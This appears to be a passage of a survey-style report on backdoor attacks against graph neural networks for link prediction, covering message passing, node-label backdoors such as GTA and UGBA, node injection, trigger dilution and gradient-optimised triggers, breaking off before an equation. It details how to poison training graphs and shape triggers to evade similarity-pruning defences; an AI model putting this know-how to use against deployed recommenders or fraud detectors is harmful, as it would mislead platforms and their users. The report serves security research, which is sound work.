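# Backdoor attacks on link prediction and dynamic graphs via node injection

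## Graph models, link prediction and backdoors on node labels

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model during training. The model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker, and then it gives the answer the attacker wants. Researchers first studied these attacks on image and text models. From 2020 they extended them to graph models, first those that classify whole graphs or single nodes and later those that predict links. The attacks on links take most of their methods from the attacks on node labels, and both depend on how a graph model computes its answers.

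### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them. In most graphs in this report, each node also has a list of numbers called its features. Cora, a citation network used throughout this literature, has 2,708 papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links. Each paper has 1,433 features, which record the words it contains, and one of seven topic labels. A graph with $N$ nodes is represented by two matrices. The adjacency matrix $A$ has $A_{ij}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share a link and 0 otherwise, and the feature matrix $X$ has one row per node.

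A graph neural network (GNN) computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbours, a procedure that the field calls message passing. The standard example is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced for labelling nodes. With two layers it computes

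$$Z = \hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W_0)\,W_1, \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node a link to itself, so that its own features are included in the sum. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds each node's number of links $\tilde{d}_i$, including the self-link. The trainable weights $W_0$ first recombine each node's features. Multiplication by $\hat{A}$ then replaces each node's row with a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours, in which neighbour $j$ of node $i$ has weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\tilde{d}_j}$. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the second layer repeats the recombination and summing with new weights $W_1$. After two layers, a node's vector depends on nodes up to two links away. To classify nodes, a softmax function turns each row of $Z$ into class probabilities, and training adjusts the weights to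 fit the nodes whose labels are known, which may be very few. Kipf and Welling used 20 per class on the citation networks.

This design is attractive to attackers because an injected node's features can get more weight in a layer than the target node's own. If a new node with no other links is attached to a node with three neighbours, the old node then has degree 5 and the new node has degree 2, counting self-links. The new node's features have weight $1/\sqrt{10}$, about 0.32, in the old node's sum, while the old node's own features have weight $1/5$.

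### Predicting links with a graph autoencoder

Link prediction means estimating whether two nodes are, or will be, connected. It underlies friend recommendation, the completion of knowledge graphs and the search for protein interactions. The model that most attack papers use is the graph autoencoder, from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*. Its first half, the encoder, is the two-layer GCN above without the softmax, so that row $i$ of $Z$ is an embedding $z_i$ of node $i$. The decoder scores a pair by the inner product of its two embeddings:

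$$p_{ij} = \sigma(z_i^{\top} z_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. An inner product of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a value of 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. The decoder has no trainable weights, so everything the model has learned about a pair is in the two embeddings. Anyone who can push both embeddings in the same direction can raise the score.

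Training needs examples of pairs with a link and pairs without one, and the two are badly out of balance. Cora has some 3.7 million possible pairs, several hundred for every real link. Kipf and Welling dealt with this by giving the real links more weight in training, and they named sampling the non-links as an alternative. The sampled version is the one that Sun, Dai and Wu (2024), in *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks*, set out. They take the set $E^{+}$ of real links, draw an equally large random set $E^{-}$ of non-links, and choose the weights $\theta$ that maximise

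$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(i,j)\in E^{+}} \log p_{ij} + \sum_{(i,j)\in E^{-}} \log(1-p_{ij}).$$

The first sum rewards high scores for real links, the second rewards low scores for non-links.

To test the model, Kipf and Welling hid 10% of the citation links and mixed them with the same number of unlinked pairs. The model scored a hidden link above an unlinked pair about 91% of the time on Cora and 96% on the larger Pubmed network. Without node features, these figures fell to 84% and 82%. The predictions thus depend in good part on node features, which matters for security because whoever adds a node also sets its features. A variational version of the model learns a mean and a variance for each embedding and samples from them. Attack papers usually test both versions.

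In the transductive setting, the training graph already contains every node the model will be applied to, and only some labels or links are missing. In the inductive setting, the trained model must handle nodes that were not in that graph, such as new users of a social network. An attacker in the inductive setting therefore has to build a trigger that works on targets unknown at the time of poisoning.

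Graphs can also be static or dynamic. A static graph is one fixed pair of matrices. A discrete-time dynamic graph is a sequence of snapshots, say one per week, each a complete graph. A continuous-time dynamic graph is a stream of timestamped interactions, each recording that node $u$ contacted node $v$ at time $t$. Unlike snapshots, the stream preserves the order of events within each interval. Link prediction on dynamic graphs usually means predicting links in the next snapshot or at a given later time.

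### What a backdoor is, and what its author knows

An evasion attack alters the input at test time to make the trained model err, without changing the model itself. Ordinary poisoning corrupts the training data, so the finished model performs worse overall, which its owner may well notice. A backdoor attacker also interferes with training, but aims for a model that passes every routine check and fails only where the trigger appears. This requires a second intervention, because someone has to place the trigger in the graph at test time.

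The goal thus has two parts. Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Backdoor*, wrote them down for graph classification, and Sun and colleagues carried them over to links. Let $f_c$ be the model trained on clean data, $f_b$ the backdoored one, $e$ a pair of nodes, $\tilde{e}$ the same pair with the trigger attached, and $T$ the attacker's chosen answer. The attacker wants

$$f_b(\tilde{e}) = T \quad\text{and}\quad f_b(e) = f_c(e).$$

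Four measures describe an attack's effects. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked targets for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. The average misclassification confidence (AMC) is the mean score that the model gives to the successfully attacked targets. For normal behaviour, the AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model scores a real link higher than a non-link, with ties counting as half. The benign performance drop (BPD) is the clean model's AUC minus the backdoored model's AUC on clean data, so a negative value means that the backdoored model did better. Papers also report a poisoning rate, the share of the training data that carries the trigger, but they divide by different totals. Sun and colleagues, for example, poison pairs of nodes but divide by the number of nodes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor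 Attack* that attaching triggers to many test nodes at once distorts the ASR.

A white-box attacker knows the target model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients, which show how small changes to the graph would affect the output. A black-box attacker cannot see the model's internals. Much of the work on graph backdoors assumes that the attacker can read the training graph but knows nothing about the model. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate model and builds a trigger against it, hoping that the trigger will transfer to the target model. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) calls this setting black-box, while *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls nearly the same setting gray-box. A "black-box" attack in this field may therefore still assume that the attacker can read all the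 training data, which is a strong assumption for an outsider.

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker supplies data or a model. In data poisoning, the victim trains a model on a graph that the attacker has corrupted. In model poisoning, the attacker distributes a trained model that already contains the backdoor. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (Liu and Li, 2025) draws this distinction.

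### How a backdoor on node labels works

*Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the general procedure. The attacker chooses a small set of training nodes, links a trigger to each, and changes the nodes' labels to a single target class. The trigger is typically a subgraph of a few nodes with their own features. The victim then trains a GNN on this graph. Because the poisoned nodes share little besides the trigger and the label, the model learns to associate the two. At test time the attacker links the trigger to a new node, message passing carries the trigger's features into that node's vector, and the model assigns the target class.

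On a social network, the trigger could be a handful of fake accounts that connect to a user. Dai and colleagues argue that false labels are easy to supply too, since platforms that hunt for malicious users often collect labels from user reports. Zhang and colleagues argue the opposite about Twitter, which they say keeps its labels for fake accounts in a well-protected internal system that an outsider could hardly tamper with. The realism of most of these attacks depends on whether an attacker can falsify labels, which varies by application.

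Backdoors appeal to attackers partly because they take less work per target than evasion. An evasion attacker who edits links must search for the best edits again for every target, and the number of possible edits grows with the square of the number of nodes. A backdoor attacker does one round of work before training and then only has to attach a trigger to each new target.

### From random subgraphs to in-distribution triggers

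The simplest trigger is a random one. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2020) attacks the classification of whole graphs with a method that later authors call SBA. The attacker adds no nodes, but picks a few existing ones in a training graph at random, replaces the links among them with a fixed pattern, and changes the graph's label. The versions of SBA that attach a small subgraph to a single node are later adaptations, which Dai and colleagues used as baselines.

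In the same year, Xi and colleagues replaced the fixed pattern with a learned one. Their attack, GTA (Graph Trojaning Attack), trains a small neural network, the trigger generator, to produce a trigger that fits the subgraph under attack. An attention network first encodes each node of the subgraph together with its surroundings. One learned function then sets the trigger's links, joining two nodes when the cosine similarity of their transformed encodings reaches 0.5, and another generates the trigger's features. Training alternates between adjusting the model to keep its original behaviour on clean graphs and adjusting the generator so that graphs with the trigger have embeddings close to those of the target class. Because GTA works on embeddings, the attacker does not need to know anything about the classifier that a victim later puts on top.

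GTA also began with whole-graph classification, and Xi and colleagues treat node classification as an extension with stronger assumptions. In this extension, the attacker has access to the graph and the classifier, replaces an existing subgraph with the trigger, and targets all unlabelled nodes close enough for message passing to reach them. GTA reached an ASR of 89.7% on a Bitcoin transaction network, against 68.6% for the better of two triggers that were the same everywhere. On a network of Facebook pages the figures were 69.1% and 59.6%, so fitting the trigger to its surroundings helped in both cases. Xi and colleagues suggest that Facebook was harder because its features are binary, which gives the trigger generator fewer options.

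Dai and colleagues then applied both kinds of trigger to inductive node classification and found two weaknesses. First, the attacks needed many poisoned nodes. On OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, GTA succeeded on 37.4% of targets with 80 poisoned nodes and needed 2,400 to reach 94.8%, while the SBA variants stayed below 0.1% with 80. Second, the triggers were easy to detect, because linked nodes in real networks tend to resemble each other and trigger nodes did not resemble the nodes they were attached to. Deleting the 10% of links that joined the least similar nodes cut GTA's success from 94.8% to 1.4%.

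Their own attack, UGBA (Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack), addresses the two separately. To save budget, it poisons representative nodes instead of random ones. It trains a GCN on the clean graph, clusters the node embeddings within each class other than the target, and scores each node by its distance from the cluster's centre plus a penalty for its number of links. It penalises links because a false label on a well-connected node would disturb many neighbours and might noticeably reduce accuracy. (Dai and colleagues write that they take the nodes with the highest scores, but by their reasoning they should take the lowest.) To hide the trigger, UGBA requires a cosine similarity of at least $T$ between the features of the nodes $u$ and $v$ joined by each link inside the trigger, and by the link between the trigger and its host. In training, this becomes a penalty of $\max(0,\, T-\mathrm{sim}(u,v))$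 for each link. UGBA trains the trigger generator against a surrogate GCN in two nested loops. The inner loop trains the surrogate on the poisoned graph, and the outer loop improves the triggers so that the surrogate assigns the target class to any node that carries one.

The table shows the ASR, in per cent, that Dai and colleagues measured for triggers of at most three nodes, averaged over three target architectures. The figure before the slash was measured without a defence, and the figure after it with dissimilar links pruned.

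| Network (poisoned nodes) | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA | UGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (10) | 34.9 / 16.7 | 42.5 / 19.6 | 90.3 / 17.6 | 97.0 / 98.9 |
| Pubmed (40) | 30.4 / 22.1 | 32.0 / 22.1 | 86.6 / 28.1 | 92.3 / 92.9 |
| Flickr (80) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 88.6 / 0.0 | 97.4 / 90.3 |
| OGB-arxiv (160) | 0.7 / 0.0 | 11.3 / 0.0 | 75.0 / 0.0 | 96.6 / 93.1 |

UGBA has a moderate lead without a defence, except on OGB-arxiv. Its lead under pruning needs a caveat because the defence deletes links of low cosine similarity, and UGBA trains its triggers to have high cosine similarity. The comparison with TDGIA and AGIA, two evasion attacks that add nodes at test time, also needs a caveat because only UGBA alters the training data. Against a GCN with pruning on OGB-arxiv, TDGIA and AGIA succeeded about 66% of the time and UGBA 94%.

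A cosine similarity constraint compares only the directions of the feature vectors of a trigger node and its neighbour, so a node can satisfy it and still have features unlike any others in the graph. DPGBA, the Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack of 2024, addresses this gap. According to Chen and colleagues, it was motivated by the observation that the triggers of earlier methods often fall outside the distribution of the real data. DPGBA adds an adversarial loss of the kind used in image generation, which pushes the generator towards features that pass for real ones.

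However, a trigger node can look typical of the graph without resembling its neighbours. Pan and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. On OGB-arxiv, the average was 0.83 for clean nodes, 0.80 for UGBA's trigger nodes, −0.10 for GTA's and only 0.09 for DPGBA's.

### Where this line stands in 2026

Recent work has focused more on the conditions behind the high success rates than on raising them further. One condition is that attacker and victim train their models in the same way. Liu and Li built triggers against a supervised GCN on Pubmed and tested them on models trained by other methods. GTA's success rate fell from 88.8% on the GCN to 31.5% on a contrastive model, which learns without labels by comparing altered views of a graph. On a model that adapts a pre-trained network with learned prompts, the success rate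 was 21.3% for GTA, 19.6% for DPGBA and 38.2% for UGBA. Changing the architecture within supervised training did not cause a similar drop, so the high transfer rates in earlier papers are evidence about a narrower range of victims than "black-box" suggests.

Another condition is whether the attacker controls the labels. A clean-label attack adds triggers to training examples without changing their labels, so the attacker can poison only nodes that already belong to the target class. Zhang and colleagues adapted the older attacks to this setting and tested them on Pubmed. With 100 poisoned nodes, the success rate was 38.4% for GTA, 64.2% for DPGBA and 71.1% for UGBA, and tripling the number of poisoned nodes changed these figures by less than half a percentage point. They argue that the model can already predict a correctly labelled node's label from other information, so it doesn't learn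 to rely on the trigger. Among the three nodes that mattered most to a prediction on Cora, 42.4% were trigger nodes under UGBA and 21.0% under GTA. Their own attack, BA-Logic, poisons target-class nodes about which a clean model is uncertain and trains the trigger to rank as the most important part of the input. They report higher success rates than the adapted attacks.

Some attacks use a trigger other than an added subgraph. For graphs with several types of node, Chen and colleagues use a single new link between the poisoned node and a preselected node. SPEAR, a more recent attack, changes no links and instead writes the trigger into the features of the target nodes. Pan and colleagues found that RIGBD, a defence that deletes links at random and looks for nodes whose predictions swing, held the success rate of subgraph attacks below 15% on every dataset. SPEAR's success rate stayed above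 60% on every dataset and above 89% on most. However, SPEAR requires the attacker to rewrite the features of nodes already in the graph. An attacker who can only add new nodes cannot do this, because a new node influences the others only through its links.

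## Moving the attack to a pair of nodes by adding new ones

An attacker can connect a trigger to a single target node with one new link. A predicted link depends on two nodes, which changes both where the trigger has to go and what counts as a false label. In *Link-Backdoor*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) present their attack as the first backdoor on link prediction. Sun and colleagues later reduced the trigger to a single new node.

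### What changes when the target is a link

Zheng and colleagues give two reasons why the older backdoors cannot be applied directly to link prediction. Attacks on whole-graph classification change a summary of the entire graph, which has little effect on the score of any one pair. Some attacks on node labels write their trigger into the target node's features, but the links in the usual benchmarks have no features. Links elsewhere can carry data, such as the amount of a payment, but the graph autoencoder uses only whether a link exists. Subgraph triggers pose a milder problem, which is where to put them. Zheng and colleagues solved this by making the two target nodes part of the trigger, which let them run GTA and a random-subgraph attack on links as baselines.

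Where the new node attaches matters because the decoder takes the inner product of two embeddings. If the attacker attaches it only to $u$, and $v$ is far away in the graph, $z_u$ changes by some vector $\Delta$ and $z_v$ stays the same, so the decoder's output changes by $\Delta^{\top} z_v$. This change is large only if the new node's features happen to align with $z_v$. The attacker could arrange that by copying $v$'s features into the new node, but would then need a different trigger for each target. If the new node attaches to both $u$ and $v$, both embeddings gain a similar component, and the output gains the inner product of that component with itself. This works for any pair, so the smallest general-purpose trigger for a link is one new node with two links.

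An attacker who gives a node a false label leaves the graph's links and features unchanged. The label of a pair, however, is the entry $A_{uv}$ of the adjacency matrix, so falsely labelling an unlinked pair as linked changes that entry from 0 to 1. In a graph autoencoder, this adds an edge that message passing then uses. In *FakeEdge*, Dong et al. (2022) call this the "dual role" of a target link, which belongs to both the input and the output of the task.

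In a backdoor attack, using a link as both a training label and a path for message passing creates a mismatch between training and use. A poisoned training pair has the trigger and a direct link, while the pair attacked at test time has only the trigger. The direct link mixes each endpoint's features into the other's embedding, which tends to raise the score, so the model may fit the poisoned pair without learning much about the trigger. Dong et al. studied the same mismatch in ordinary link prediction and found that reducing it improved several models. A training program can avoid the mismatch by keeping the pair's link as the label but leaving it out of message passing.

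Relabelling also affects how often the pair is used in training. Sampled training uses only as many unlinked pairs as there are real links, so an unlinked pair in Cora with a trigger would appear in about one draw in 700, while a pair with a false link is a training example every time. The trigger's own links also count as real links, so training favours high scores between the new node and each endpoint, which further pushes the model to place the two endpoints close together.

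How easily an attacker can falsify these labels depends on the attacker's position. *Trojaning the Alignment* (2026) considers graph foundation models, which a developer trains on large public graphs and adapts to many tasks. The attacker can corrupt the public graph but not the node labels, because the victim assigns those separately. In link prediction, the links in the public graph are the labels, so whoever supplies the dataset can falsify them by adding edges. An outsider who can only open fake accounts is more limited than in node classification, because the outsider cannot add a link between two other people's accounts.

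### Node injection as an operation

Node injection means changing a graph only by adding new nodes, with their features and links. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, write it as a pair of enlarged matrices. If a graph has $N$ nodes and the attacker adds $m$, then

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ B^{\top} & C \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{new}} \end{bmatrix}.$$

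The $N \times m$ block $B$ records the links between old and new nodes, and the $m \times m$ block $C$ records the links among the new ones. The adjacency matrix grows from $N \times N$ to $(N+m)\times(N+m)$, and the feature matrix gains $m$ rows. Adding two nodes to Cora, for example, enlarges its adjacency matrix from 2,708 by 2,708 to 2,710 by 2,710. Node injection leaves the original blocks $A$ and $X$ unchanged, whereas rewiring links or editing features changes entries inside them.

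By this definition, relabelling a pair of existing nodes is not node injection, because it changes an entry of $A$. In training, the published backdoors on static link prediction therefore inject nodes to make the trigger and also alter one existing entry for each poisoned pair. Zheng and colleagues argue that injected nodes make their attack realistic because existing data stay unmodified, but only the trigger leaves existing data unmodified. Sun and colleagues explicitly assume a stronger attacker, who can add edges as well as nodes. At test time, the attacker only has to attach the trigger, so no existing entry has to change.

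### Limits on what the attacker may add

Without limits, an attacker could swamp the graph with new nodes. Chen, Yang and colleagues restrict the number of new nodes and the number of links per node, and keep every feature between the lowest and highest values in the original graph. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023), which develops a certified defence, allows $\rho$ new nodes with at most $\tau$ links each, so the attacker can add no more than $\rho\tau$ links. Most of this work aims to make a node classifier err, which requires one link to the target. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) counts that link against the limit. A trigger that connects directly to both nodes in a pair needs two links, one to each node.

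*GANI* (2022) bases its limits for new nodes on what is normal in the graph under attack. Each new node gets the average number of non-zero features. Its number of links is sampled, since many new nodes of equal degree would be easy to spot, and capped at twice the average degree. A node in Cora has four links on average, so the cap there would be eight. The triggers in link backdoors are large by that standard. If Sun and colleagues poison 1% of Cora, they attach one node to 27 pairs, which takes up to 54 links.

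Zheng and colleagues set one limit on the trigger's links, $Q_A$, and another on its features, $Q_X$. In their experiments they add two nodes and allow at most five trigger links. This limit has no effect, because two new nodes and two target nodes form six possible pairs, and excluding the target pair itself leaves only five possible trigger links. Their list of settings gives no value for $Q_X$. They also report that the injected nodes make up 0.05% of the graph on average, which fits two or three new nodes in total, not two for every poisoned pair. All the poisoned pairs must then share the same few new nodes, and the limit of five links per trigger does not bound how many links each new node has in total.

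It is not obvious which limit matters most. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) varied all three in attacks on node classification. The number of new nodes had the largest effect, followed by the number of links. With three new nodes per target, the GCN's accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% on every dataset. Allowing more features helped least, and the gain levelled off at one and a half times the standard limit. However, *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (2020) found that the choice of features matters a good deal. The attack became much weaker when the new nodes had random features taken from the original graph and the attacker could optimise only their links. The two results are compatible because the first experiment varied how many features the attacker could set, while the second varied whether the attacker could choose them.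 Neither experiment tested link prediction, where the choice of features may matter more because the decoder compares embeddings directly.

Choosing features for the new nodes is also difficult because an attacker may not know how the victim selects and processes the raw data. The 2020 study tested random features for this reason. An earlier poisoning attack, *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (2019), avoided the problem by giving all its fake nodes average feature values and optimising only their links and labels.

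### New nodes compared with rewiring

Chen, Yang and colleagues show that node injection need not be weaker than rewiring, even though it leaves every existing link in place. Suppose an attacker with full access would add a link between $u$ and $v$ to make a model misclassify $u$. An attacker who can only add nodes can instead link a new node $w$ to both and choose its features so that the model makes the same prediction for $u$ as it would with the direct link. The attacker can then adjust the features further to do more damage. This is the same arrangement as the smallest link trigger, used here to change a node's predicted label.

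For a linear GNN, Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best rewiring attack, with an equal or smaller budget. However, the injection budget counts new nodes, each of which may bring several links and a full set of features, while the rewiring budget counts single changes to existing links and features. The proof also covers only test-time attacks on node label prediction, without a defence. It shows how flexible new nodes are, but not that they make better backdoors. The closest evidence for link prediction comes from Zheng and colleagues, whose attack succeeded less often when it used existing nodes instead of injected ones.

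This flexibility can make the attack easier to defend against. Chen, Yang and colleagues show that as the attacker optimises $w$'s features, $w$ becomes less similar to $u$. Removing links between dissimilar nodes, the defence that cut GTA's success on node labels, can then undo much of the damage. Under such a defence, the injection attacks in their experiments did less harm than rewiring unless the attacker also tried to preserve similarity.

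### Who has to accept the new links

The usual argument for node injection is that it is practical. *Resisting Graph Adversarial Attack via Cooperative Homophilous Augmentation* (2022) notes that an attacker can rarely manipulate other users of a social network but can easily open new accounts. This doesn't explain how the attacker would link those accounts to existing users. *Node Injection Link Stealing Attack*, by Zari, Parra-Arnau and colleagues, compares injecting a node to sending a friend request. It describes a privacy attack that reveals a target's hidden links by attaching a node to the target and observing which predictions change. In its set-up, a user names a target and the server makes the link, whereas on most social networks the recipient of a friend request has to accept it first.

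Whether an attacker can link a new node to both targets depends on the network. On a site where users can follow anyone, a fake account can follow both targets without their consent. Someone who writes a new paper can cite any two old ones, and because the citation benchmarks ignore the direction of links, the new paper's features affect the embeddings of the papers it cites. On a friendship network, the owners of both target accounts would have to accept the fake one.

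The attacker may own one of the two accounts. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) describes an attack that places a new fake node next to an existing fake account so that both escape detection. An attacker who controls the existing account can create that link freely. In link prediction, such an attacker might want a platform to recommend their own account to a stranger. Only the stranger then has to accept the trigger node, but a stranger who accepts one fake account might well have accepted the attacker's own account directly. The attack makes more sense where it is easy to attach a node to each endpoint but hard to create the target link.

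Zheng and colleagues illustrate the attack with online shopping. A malicious client adds fake transactions to the data that train a recommender system, and later uses them as a trigger to have a chosen product recommended to someone else. If the graph links only clients to products, no node can be a neighbour of both a client and a product, so the smallest trigger, which needs such a node, is impossible. A fake client could instead buy both the chosen product and something the victim has already bought. The fake client is then one step from the product and two steps from the victim, which is close enough for a two-layer model, and the victim does not have to accept anything. This attack is plausible, but Zheng and colleagues did not test it. Their experiments used networks with one kind of node and attached new nodes directly to the target pair.

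### Access before training and again at test time

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) describes a backdoor on node labels as a single attachment operation that the attacker uses both before training and at test time. In link prediction, the operation acts on two nodes. With Sun and colleagues' trigger on Cora, the attacker must add about 54 links before training, then two more for every pair attacked later.

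The attack also requires the model's operator to run the trained model on an updated graph, one that includes the links attaching the trigger to the new target pair. If the operator computes embeddings once and keeps using them, the trigger has no effect until the next update. Deleting the fake account after training does not remove the backdoor, because it is stored in the model's weights. The attacker can open another account with the same features and use it as the trigger.

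This later access is easy to overlook because it takes one line of code in an experiment. In their work on graphs with several types of node, Chen and colleagues treat activation as a problem separate from the effort of poisoning, and call activation inefficient and unreliable in realistic graphs. Anyone with this access could also attack the model at test time without having poisoned it, so the value of poisoning depends on how much it adds to the effect of the new links.

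### What a shared neighbour does without a backdoor

A simplified calculation shows that the new links can have a large effect by themselves. Two nodes $u$ and $v$ share no features and have no neighbours, and the model is one linear graph-convolution layer with self-loops. Its weights are the identity matrix, so the model is untrained and has no backdoor. Each node's embedding is its feature vector, so the inner product is 0 and the score is 0.5.

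Now add a node $w$ with 14 binary features that neither $u$ nor $v$ has, and link it to both. (Fourteen is about 1% of Cora's 1,433 features, one of the sizes that Sun and colleagues tested.) Counting self-loops, $u$ and $v$ have degree 2 and $w$ has degree 3. The new embeddings are

$$z_u = \tfrac{1}{2}x_u + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{6}}x_w, \qquad z_v = \tfrac{1}{2}x_v + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{6}}x_w.$$

All products between different nodes are zero, which leaves

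$$z_u^{\top} z_v = \frac{x_w^{\top}x_w}{6} = \frac{14}{6} \approx 2.33, \qquad \sigma(2.33) \approx 0.91.$$

The score has risen from 0.5 to 0.91 because the two nodes now share a neighbour. If $w$ were attached only to $u$, the inner product would still be 0.

A second layer makes the effect stronger because $u$ and $v$ now receive each other's features through $w$. If $u$ and $v$ also have 14 features each, the score reaches 0.97.

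The result reflects a general property of these models. Dong, Guo and Chawla (2023), in *Pure Message Passing Can Estimate Common Neighbor for Link Prediction*, prove that for a one-layer GCN with random features and random weights, the expected inner product of two unlinked nodes is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[z_u^{\top} z_v\right] = \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}} \sum_{k} \frac{1}{\tilde{d}_k},$$

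where the sum runs over the neighbours that $u$ and $v$ share, $\tilde{d}$ is the degree with the self-loop, and $C$ is a constant. With $C = 14$ and $w$ as the only shared neighbour, this gives 14/6 again. The reason is that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Products between different neighbours almost vanish, and only a shared neighbour, multiplied by itself, contributes much. *A Topological Perspective on Demystifying GNN-Based Link Prediction Performance* (2023) plotted both kinds of product and found that those between different neighbours centred on 0 and those of shared neighbours on 64.

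Counting shared neighbours is one of the oldest ways to predict a link, and it usually works because two people with a friend in common are more likely to meet. Any reasonable link predictor should therefore raise its score when a shared neighbour appears. An attacker who adds one at test time is exploiting correct behaviour, and this is an evasion attack whether or not anyone poisoned the training data. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) points out that a trigger imitating typical neighbours of the target class can similarly change the node label predicted by a cleanly trained model. A high attack success rate is thus weak evidence of a backdoor unless the same trigger has much less effect on a clean model.

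The calculation also suggests why the published attacks only make missing links appear. In a single linear layer, the shared neighbour's product with itself can't be negative, whatever the weights. So adding such a node tends to raise a score, and lowering one is harder. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can make the model predict a link that does not exist but cannot make it miss one that does.

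### How reuse weakens the trigger

A backdoor attacker would like to use the same node for many pairs, but degree normalisation weakens the trigger as the node gains links. If $w$ has 54 links, as it could after the attacker poisons 27 pairs, its degree with the self-loop is 55, so its features enter each endpoint's embedding with weight $1/\sqrt{110}$. The inner product falls to 14/110, about 0.13, and the score to 0.53. The trigger also weakens when the endpoints have other neighbours. The table gives the inner product and the score for the one-layer model, first when $u$ and $v$ have no other neighbours, and then when each has four others with unrelated features.

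| Links of the injected node | Endpoints with no other neighbours | Endpoints with four other neighbours each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 → 0.91 | 0.78 → 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.78 → 0.69 | 0.26 → 0.56 |
| 54 | 0.13 → 0.53 | 0.04 → 0.51 |

On a network of Flickr images, Zari and colleagues' attack found all the neighbours of targets with few links but only 78.9% of the neighbours of targets with many. They attribute the difference to dilution, since each neighbour contributes a smaller share of a well-connected node's embedding.

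The size of the effect depends on the model and its training. Dong, Guo and Chawla's formula for GraphSAGE, another common GNN, has no term for the degree of the shared neighbour, so a heavily reused trigger node would keep its influence there. With identity weights and binary features, no inner product can be negative, so no score can be below 0.5. A trained model can give unlinked pairs much lower scores, and a small increase may then not be enough to lift a pair above the cut-off. But if a clean model's score is already near 0.5 and the cut-off is 0.5, even the heavily diluted trigger could be enough. The calculation therefore can't determine how much of a published success rate is due to the shared neighbour alone.

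An attacker can counter dilution by giving the new node more features or by adding a separate node for each pair, but both use up the attack budget. In the one-layer model, a node with 54 links would need about 257 features to have the same effect as a node with two links and 14 features. That is 18% of the words in Cora's vocabulary, which would look odd for a single paper. Adding a separate node for each pair restores the full effect with only two links per node, but poisoning 27 pairs then takes 27 fake nodes, all with the same unusual features.

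## Triggers optimised with the model's gradients

An injected node loses influence when it serves many pairs, so an attacker has reason to choose its features and links carefully. Zheng and colleagues' attack, Link-Backdoor, uses gradients to do this. The attacker computes how a link predictor's scores would change with each possible trigger link and each feature of the injected nodes, then makes the changes that would raise the scores. *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack Via Iterative Gradient Attack* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) had already used a graph autoencoder's gradients to attack link prediction, but without planting a backdoor. Link-Backdoor adds the optimised pattern to the training data with false labels so that the model learns to respond to it.

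### The trigger and the attack loss

The trigger is a small subgraph made of the two target nodes and $m$ injected nodes. Its adjacency matrix $A_g$ has $2+m$ rows and columns, but its feature matrix $X_g$ has only $m$ rows, because the attacker does not change the target nodes' features. Likewise, the attacker may change an entry $A_g(i,j)$ only if node $i$ or node $j$ is injected. The trigger starts with random links.

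The attacker then needs a trained model to optimise against. In the white-box attack this is the victim's own model, which Zheng and colleagues first train on clean data, since an untrained model's gradients say little about what makes a link likely. They attach the trigger to $n$ unlinked pairs, run the model, and measure how far its scores $p_k$ are from the answer $T$ that the attacker wants:

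$$L_{\text{atk}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\,(p_k - T)^2.$$

For a link that should appear, $T=1$. In a graph autoencoder, $p_k=\sigma(s_k)$ for the pair's inner product $s_k$, and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial s_k} = -\frac{2}{n}\,p_k\,(1-p_k)^2.$$

This is negative for every score between 0 and 1. With a single target pair, a change to the trigger therefore reduces the loss exactly when it raises the inner product. The gradient of any other loss that falls as the score rises would point in the same direction.

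With many pairs, the squared loss also determines which pairs most influence the trigger. The size of the derivative peaks at a score of one third and shrinks towards zero as the score approaches 0 or 1. At a score of 0.33, it is about three times as large as at 0.05 and sixteen times as large as at 0.9. The optimised trigger is thus fitted mainly to pairs whose scores are easy to raise, and less to pairs that the model confidently treats as unlinked.

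### One update of the trigger

The attacker differentiates $L_{\text{atk}}$ with respect to every permitted entry of $A_g$ and $X_g$. Automatic differentiation treats $A_g(i,j)$ and $A_g(j,i)$ as separate variables, although in an undirected graph they describe the same link. Zheng and colleagues therefore average the two and set the diagonal to zero, so that no node gains a link to itself:

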